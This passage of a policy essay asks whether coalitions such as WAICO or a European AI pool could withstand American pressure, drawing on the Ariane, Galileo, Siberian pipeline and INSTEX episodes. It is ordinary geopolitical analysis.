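Members of such a group also have little say over when it applies pressure or what it accepts in return for stopping. In 2025 the United States suspended an export restriction in a bargain with China over rare earths. On 26 September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, according to The Business Times. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). Washington seems unlikely to accept, but the two leaders could settle matters without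 consulting either group.

WAICO has much less to withhold from the United States. Some of its members export nickel, copper and other minerals, but only China makes anything that American AI developers would find very hard to replace. Iran complained about "unilateral coercive measures" at WAICO's first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, but no report of the summit mentions a joint response to them.

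WAICO is more likely to influence the United States through competition for customers. China has given grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the AidData research lab. If those countries adopt Chinese models and standards, American companies will have fewer foreign customers, and American threats to cut off access will matter less. That would protect WAICO's members from the United States by making them more dependent on China. Neither group gives its members a way to restrain its leading state.

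### Symphonie and Ariane

European governments have several times gone ahead with joint projects that the United States opposed or tried to limit. In 1967 France and Germany agreed to build a communications satellite, Symphonie, and planned to launch it on Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing. No Europa rocket ever put a satellite into orbit, so France and Germany had to ask the United States for a launch.

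The US government did not want competitors for Intelsat, the global satellite system it had helped to found. It agreed to launch Symphonie only as an experiment, which meant that France and Germany could not use it to sell a regular telephone or television service. They accepted, and American rockets launched two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975.

By then Europe was building a replacement for Europa. Ministers meeting in Brussels in July 1973 had agreed on a package that gave each of the main countries the project it wanted most. France got the Ariane rocket, Germany a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle, and Britain a maritime communications satellite. France paid more than 60 percent of Ariane's cost. In the terms of the earlier example, the threshold was very low, because the project could have continued if almost any country except France had left.

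Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, more than six years after the decision. The members had held together, and the United States could no longer decide what European satellites could be used for. Ariane also won American customers. In May 1984, the first commercial flight by Arianespace, the company that sold the launches, carried an American communications satellite. When an American competitor complained about European subsidies, President Reagan found in 1985 that European practices were not very different from American ones and declined to retaliate. By the late 1980s Arianespace had about half of the commercial launch market. Part of this success was luck, since the United States stopped using the shuttle for most commercial satellites after the *Challenger* accident in 1986.

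The conditions on Symphonie contributed to Ariane by helping French officials, who already wanted a European launcher, persuade others. The episode supports the case for joint development, but a joint AI model would need replacing every few months, unlike Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

### Galileo

In the 1990s European governments began planning Galileo, a satellite navigation system, as an alternative to the American Global Positioning System (GPS). The American armed forces control GPS, and until May 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate.

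The United States objected to Galileo mainly because some of its planned radio signals overlapped with a new military signal for GPS. If an enemy had used Galileo in a war, American forces could not have jammed it without disrupting their own navigation. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers about the project in a letter.

The letter arrived when EU governments were vulnerable to a split. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands doubted that Galileo was worth the money, and that month EU transport ministers put off a decision. French President Jacques Chirac warned that Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States. In March 2002 all fifteen governments agreed to release €450 million for development. The American pressure may have helped the project by shifting the argument from cost to independence.

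The EU and the United States signed an agreement in June 2004. The EU changed the disputed signals so that American forces could jam Galileo locally without losing their own military signal. The United States stopped opposing the system and agreed that GPS and Galileo would offer a common civilian signal, so that one receiver could use both.

The United States went from trying to discourage the project to cooperating with it, but it also got the change it cared about most. Both sides could accept this result because the real conflict was narrow and engineers could solve it. If the United States had objected to any independent system, moving a signal would not have helped.

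Galileo also shows that independence can be slow and expensive. The private companies that were supposed to help pay for it could not agree on terms, and in 2007 the EU decided to cover the cost from public funds. The first services began in December 2016, more than twelve years after the agreement. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Competition from Galileo may have been one reason, although American users also wanted the change.

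### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, France, West Germany, Italy and Britain were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to western Europe. Their banks lent money for the project and their companies sold equipment for it. The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would make Europe dependent on Soviet gas and earn the Soviet Union foreign currency. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline.

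On 18 June 1982 President Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies that made equipment with American technology under licence. The current American rule on foreign-made chips and chipmaking machines takes a similar approach. General Electric had designed the turbines used in many of the pipeline's compressors, so the order could have stopped European factories from delivering goods they had already contracted to sell.

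The European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. Britain used a 1980 law that let ministers forbid companies to obey foreign trade restrictions, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, publicly opposed the American ban. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to ship its compressors. The United States responded by denying American oil and gas technology to the companies that delivered, but none of the four governments gave way.

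Reagan withdrew the sanctions on 13 November, after 148 days. He presented the withdrawal as an exchange, saying that the allies had agreed on a tougher common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. The allies had promised little beyond studies and a pause in new gas contracts, and France denied that it was party to any agreement. Gas from the pipeline reached France in 1984.

This is the clearest case of constraint among the European projects. The United States dropped a policy it had wanted to keep, in large part because Europeans defied it. But the Europeans had several advantages. Their companies had already received some of the American turbine parts, and a French company held a licence to make more. Each government could act without a vote by giving orders to its own companies. Reagan's position was also awkward at home, because he was still selling American grain to the Soviet Union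 while asking Europeans to give up industrial contracts.

The divide-and-conquer example assumes that a few departures make the whole effort worthless, which was not true of the pipeline. If Italy had given in, Britain would still have had good reason to deliver its own compressors. Members of an AI pool could design some of their responses the same way, so that each country benefits from carrying out its own part whatever the others do.

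### INSTEX

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and later that year he restored sanctions that applied to foreign companies as well as American ones. Britain, France and Germany wanted to preserve the agreement, which had promised Iran the benefits of trade. In August the EU updated a law that forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions. Most large companies left Iran anyway, usually citing business reasons.

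The main difficulty was that few banks would handle payments for even legal sales to Iran, because the US Treasury could have cut them off from dollars. In January 2019 the three governments created a company called INSTEX to match payments so that no money crossed the Iranian border. For example, suppose a German company sold medicine to Iran and an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios. The Italian company would pay the German one, and INSTEX's counterpart in Iran would arrange for the importer of the medicine to pay the pistachio grower.

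INSTEX, a European channel for trade with Iran, could work only if Europe bought roughly as much from Iran through it as it sold. But most of Iran's valuable exports were oil, which INSTEX did not handle. In May 2019 an American Treasury official warned INSTEX's president that anyone associated with it could lose access to the American financial system. INSTEX limited itself to food, medicine and medical equipment, which American sanctions already allowed.

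The governments stayed more united than they had at the start of Galileo. Several others joined, eventually bringing INSTEX to ten shareholder countries. But it completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020. The shareholders closed it in 2023, blaming Iran for blocking further deals. INSTEX did not lead the United States to change its sanctions.

The pool failed because companies would not use it, although no member defected. In 1982 European governments could order a factory to ship compressors that were already in its yard. In 2019 they could forbid a company to obey American sanctions, but they could not make it want to trade with Iran. For most large companies, the Iranian market was tiny compared with the American one.

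An AI pool would depend on companies as both suppliers and customers. If its members owned the computers and gave hospitals and ministries access to a joint model, they could keep the service running under American pressure, as long as they had enough chips and spare parts. If the pool rented machines from private data-centre companies, those companies would have to consider whether Nvidia would still be allowed to supply them the following year. A joint model that needed business customers to pay for its next generation would be even more exposed, because the United States could threaten those customers without acting against the member governments.
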